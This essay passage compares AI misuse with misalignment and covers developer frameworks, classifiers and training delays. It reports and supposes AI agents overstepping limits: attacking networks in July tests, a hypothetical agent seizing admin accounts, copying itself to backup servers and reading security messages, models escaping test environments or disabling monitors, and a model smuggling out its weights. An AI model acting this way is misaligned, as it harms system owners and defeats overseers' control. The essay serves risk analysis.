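Misuse is harder to count than misalignment because criminals hide their methods, while a company can read the records of its own tests. Nobody has confirmed, for example, whether AI helped with the Binance theft. But misuse appears to have caused much more damage. The FaceStealer hackers took $400 million, though only part of their method relied on AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

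### How bad could each become?

Amodei (2026) nonetheless thinks that a similar attack by more capable agents could be catastrophic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in July could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

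North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts since 2017 come to about $12.8 billion. A 6.4 per cent chance of $200 billion in damage would carry the same expected loss. But Amodei's forecast is one executive's view of what such agents could do, and it doesn't include a probability that they would do it.

The forecast also supports concern about misuse, because a criminal could order agents with the same abilities to build the same botnet. Afterward, a criminal who wants a ransom would have a reason to give the computers back, would need a working economy to spend the money in, and might be afraid of arrest. A misaligned agent might not be restrained by any of this. But people can also have very large aims, and a leader who used obedient AI to take over a country might hold on to it for decades.

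Intent is a less likely explanation for the most extreme harms. Krueger (2023) observes in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online essay about existential risk, that almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Many people would like to steal money and some would like to rule a country, so misuse is a plausible cause of those kinds of harm. If AI caused human extinction, probably few or none of the people involved would have wanted it.

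### The effect of greater generality

Almost all of the danger from misalignment comes from greater generality, because a general agent may be able to use gains that a narrow system could obtain but not use. If agents also work for days without supervision, they have more time to run into obstacles that they could remove by hacking.

Generality also increases the danger from misuse, since one system can supply several skills that its user lacks. But a general model may refuse to help with a crime, so it is unclear whether the danger from misuse grows faster or slower than the danger from misalignment. Misalignment should at least make up a larger share of the total danger than it did with narrow systems, where its share was close to zero.

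The answer depends largely on whose wishes a general model follows. A model that reliably obeys its user will stay within the task, but it will also help a user who wants to steal. If it instead reliably obeys a well-meaning developer, it will refuse to help the thief and will stay out of systems that its task doesn't cover, so its refusal of misuse is a result of alignment. Neither kind of obedience helps if the developer wants to do harm.

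### A theft that goes further than ordered

Some cases involve both misuse and misalignment. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to steal $50,000 from a company's account and then stop. The agent has a stolen password, but the company might change it before the transfer goes through. To make sure it can finish, the agent takes over the administrators' accounts, copies itself onto two backup servers and reads the security team's messages. It sends the money and stops, but leaves the copies in place. The company then spends $2 million rebuilding its systems.

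The criminal misused the agent, and the agent did something that the criminal didn't intend. The company lost $2.05 million. It would have lost nothing without the criminal, and only $50,000 if the agent had done just what the criminal asked. Most of the loss therefore depended on both the misuse and the agent's unintended action, so it makes little sense to ask which was mainly responsible.

Small changes to the story would change the classification. If the criminal had said "do whatever it takes", the extra access might count as part of the order. In a discussion under the essay, Krueger suggests that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications, which would leave many such cases without a definite answer. And if another thief later found and used the copies on the backup servers, the agent's misalignment would have enabled that thief's misuse.

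Rob Bensinger, another participant in that discussion, proposed a rule for mixed cases. If someone tries to become a dictator with an AI system but fails to align it, Bensinger would count the disaster as an accident, because the person's aims make no difference if they can't achieve them. The rule seems right for a complete loss of control but is less helpful for the theft, since the criminal did get the $50,000.

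### Causes further back

Explanations based on misalignment or misuse tend to focus on the person or system that acted last. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this leaves out much of how technology causes harm. They propose a third perspective, structural risk, which considers how a technology changes people's situation and incentives, and how those incentives affect the way people build and use it.

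Their historical example is the role railways may have played in the First World War. European armies relied on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a vast war, although others dispute it. If so, the railways contributed to the war while running as intended, without anyone having to misuse them.

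Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking whether the danger would shrink if one person behaved differently. If stopping a criminal or making an engineer more careful would greatly reduce the danger, it makes sense to concentrate on that person. In a structural case, the danger would remain about the same because others face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such a case to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

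An apparent accident can also have structural causes. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but improving it would not have changed the decision to switch off the brake.

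Hacking could create structural risk between countries. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, a government that wants only to protect itself may have a reason to break into a rival's network early, and the rival has the same reason. This could happen even if each government's systems did exactly what it wanted. Companies could also face this kind of pressure. If a fund lets its trading agents make payments without approval, it might be faster than its competitors. They could then feel obliged to do the same, and agents across the industry would be able to take a wider range of actions.

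Krueger goes further than Zwetsloot and Dafoe and thinks that most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like the risk from climate change. He thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests someone malicious who intended the result. He expects something in between, where fairly selfish people knowingly accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He calls the division between accident and misuse harmful and asks people to use it only with caveats.

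Several AI researchers disagreed with Krueger about the terminology. Rohin Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if nobody in particular was at fault. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would make people think developers only needed to be more careful, when competition would keep pushing them to be less careful.

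Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction between disasters that developers intend and disasters they don't, because newcomers often assume that any warning about AI is about bad people. But he agreed that some disasters fit neither "accident" nor "misuse", such as a war in which each country's AI tries to win as instructed and the fighting kills everyone.

"Misalignment" is narrower than "accident", since the Uber crash didn't involve a system with the wrong goal, but Krueger's complaint about responsibility applies to both terms. Describing the July attack as misalignment identifies what was wrong with the agents, but not people's decisions about how to test them. According to IST, all the incidents it reviewed had some safety filters off, no live monitoring and some route to the internet. These conditions show that developers could have prevented much of the harm without first fixing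 the models' goals. They don't prove that competition was to blame, since OpenAI turned its filters off for the test.

### Safeguards for each stage

Companies that build these models have to prepare for both dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version is dated 15 April 2025, tracks three capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It defines this as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. At that level, the framework lists different safeguards for each capability:

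| Capability at the High level | Against misuse | Against misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Before release outside the company | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | Before release outside the company | Before large-scale use inside the company |
| AI self-improvement | None listed | None listed |

All three also require security controls. A separate provision requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with any of these capabilities can also carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

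Cybersecurity is the only row with both kinds of safeguard, because hacking is so convertible. A model that can break into other people's systems may also be able to break out of its own test environment or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI says this could undermine its ability to track and reduce every other risk.

The framework treats a system's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources as a subject for further research. Its definition covers systems that do these things either on instruction or on their own initiative, so for this ability, at least, the company doesn't need to decide in advance whether the danger is misuse or misalignment.

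eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the framework and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI discusses protection against cyber abuse separately from alignment and monitoring.

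OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists cybersecurity and loss of control as separate risks. A convertible skill such as hacking can fall under both, because loss of control is one possible result of hacking.

The balance between the dangers of misuse and misalignment also changes as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards by stage. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. When employees start to use them, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour, and on public release it protects against both misuse and misalignment. Before release, few people could misuse a model, but the model may already be able to attack the company's own network, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

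Anthropic's recent decisions follow a similar pattern. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how well the developer tests them. Whether the developer loses control of it depends on careful training, the ability to see what the model is doing internally, and a willingness to hold it back. Three delays that Amodei describes deal with different parts of this:

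- *Training.* Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company has put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted this.
- *Use inside the company.* According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Anthropic limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
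- *General release.* Anthropic has also paused the release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block harmful requests. Amodei said they weren't yet good enough for more capable models.

The training delay can help against both misuse and misalignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the security work concerns the model's weights. Anyone who stole them could ignore Anthropic's classifiers and its rules about users. A misaligned model might also try to smuggle the weights out itself, and good security would make both kinds of theft harder.

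Misuse classifiers may also stop some misaligned behaviour. A classifier that blocks attack code can block it whether a criminal asked for it or an agent decided to write it. This may be part of why the summer's incidents happened in tests where developers had turned these classifiers off.

### Which limits close which route?

A developer can limit a system's goals, its action space, its horizon or the people who may use it. Each limit has a different effect on the two routes to general power:

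| Limit | Route through the system's own goals | Route through a person |
|---|---|---|
| Goals: it cares only about its assigned task and stays within the rules | Closed, if the goals hold up in new situations | Open |
| Action space: it can't spend money or reach outside computers | Closed, unless it gets a person or another system to act for it | Partly closed, since the person must do those steps |
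| Horizon: it counts only results from the next day | Closed to slow gains, open to quick ones | Open, because the person can plan further ahead |
| Permitted users: only vetted people can use it | Open | Closed to outsiders who can't steal or copy the system, open to the people allowed in |

Even perfect limits on an AI's goals wouldn't prevent misuse, since the owner decides what to do with the gains. Misalignment can remain even when users are vetted, as the people testing the agents in July were OpenAI's own staff and didn't want the agents to attack anyone.

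Limiting the action space is the only one of the four that directly hinders both routes, but it also reduces usefulness the most. A system that can only print a list of software flaws can't repair them, and a malicious reader can still use the list.

Whether misuse or misalignment is the larger danger matters more to a developer who can address only one of them than to one who can address both. Suppose misuse causes 80 per cent of the expected harm from a system, misalignment causes the other 20 per cent, and no harm involves both. Suppose also that vetting users would prevent nine-tenths of the harm from misuse, and better training would prevent nine-tenths of the harm from misalignment. Vetting alone would leave 28 per cent of the original harm, and training alone would leave 82 per cent. Doing both would leave 10 per cent, even if the original shares were reversed.
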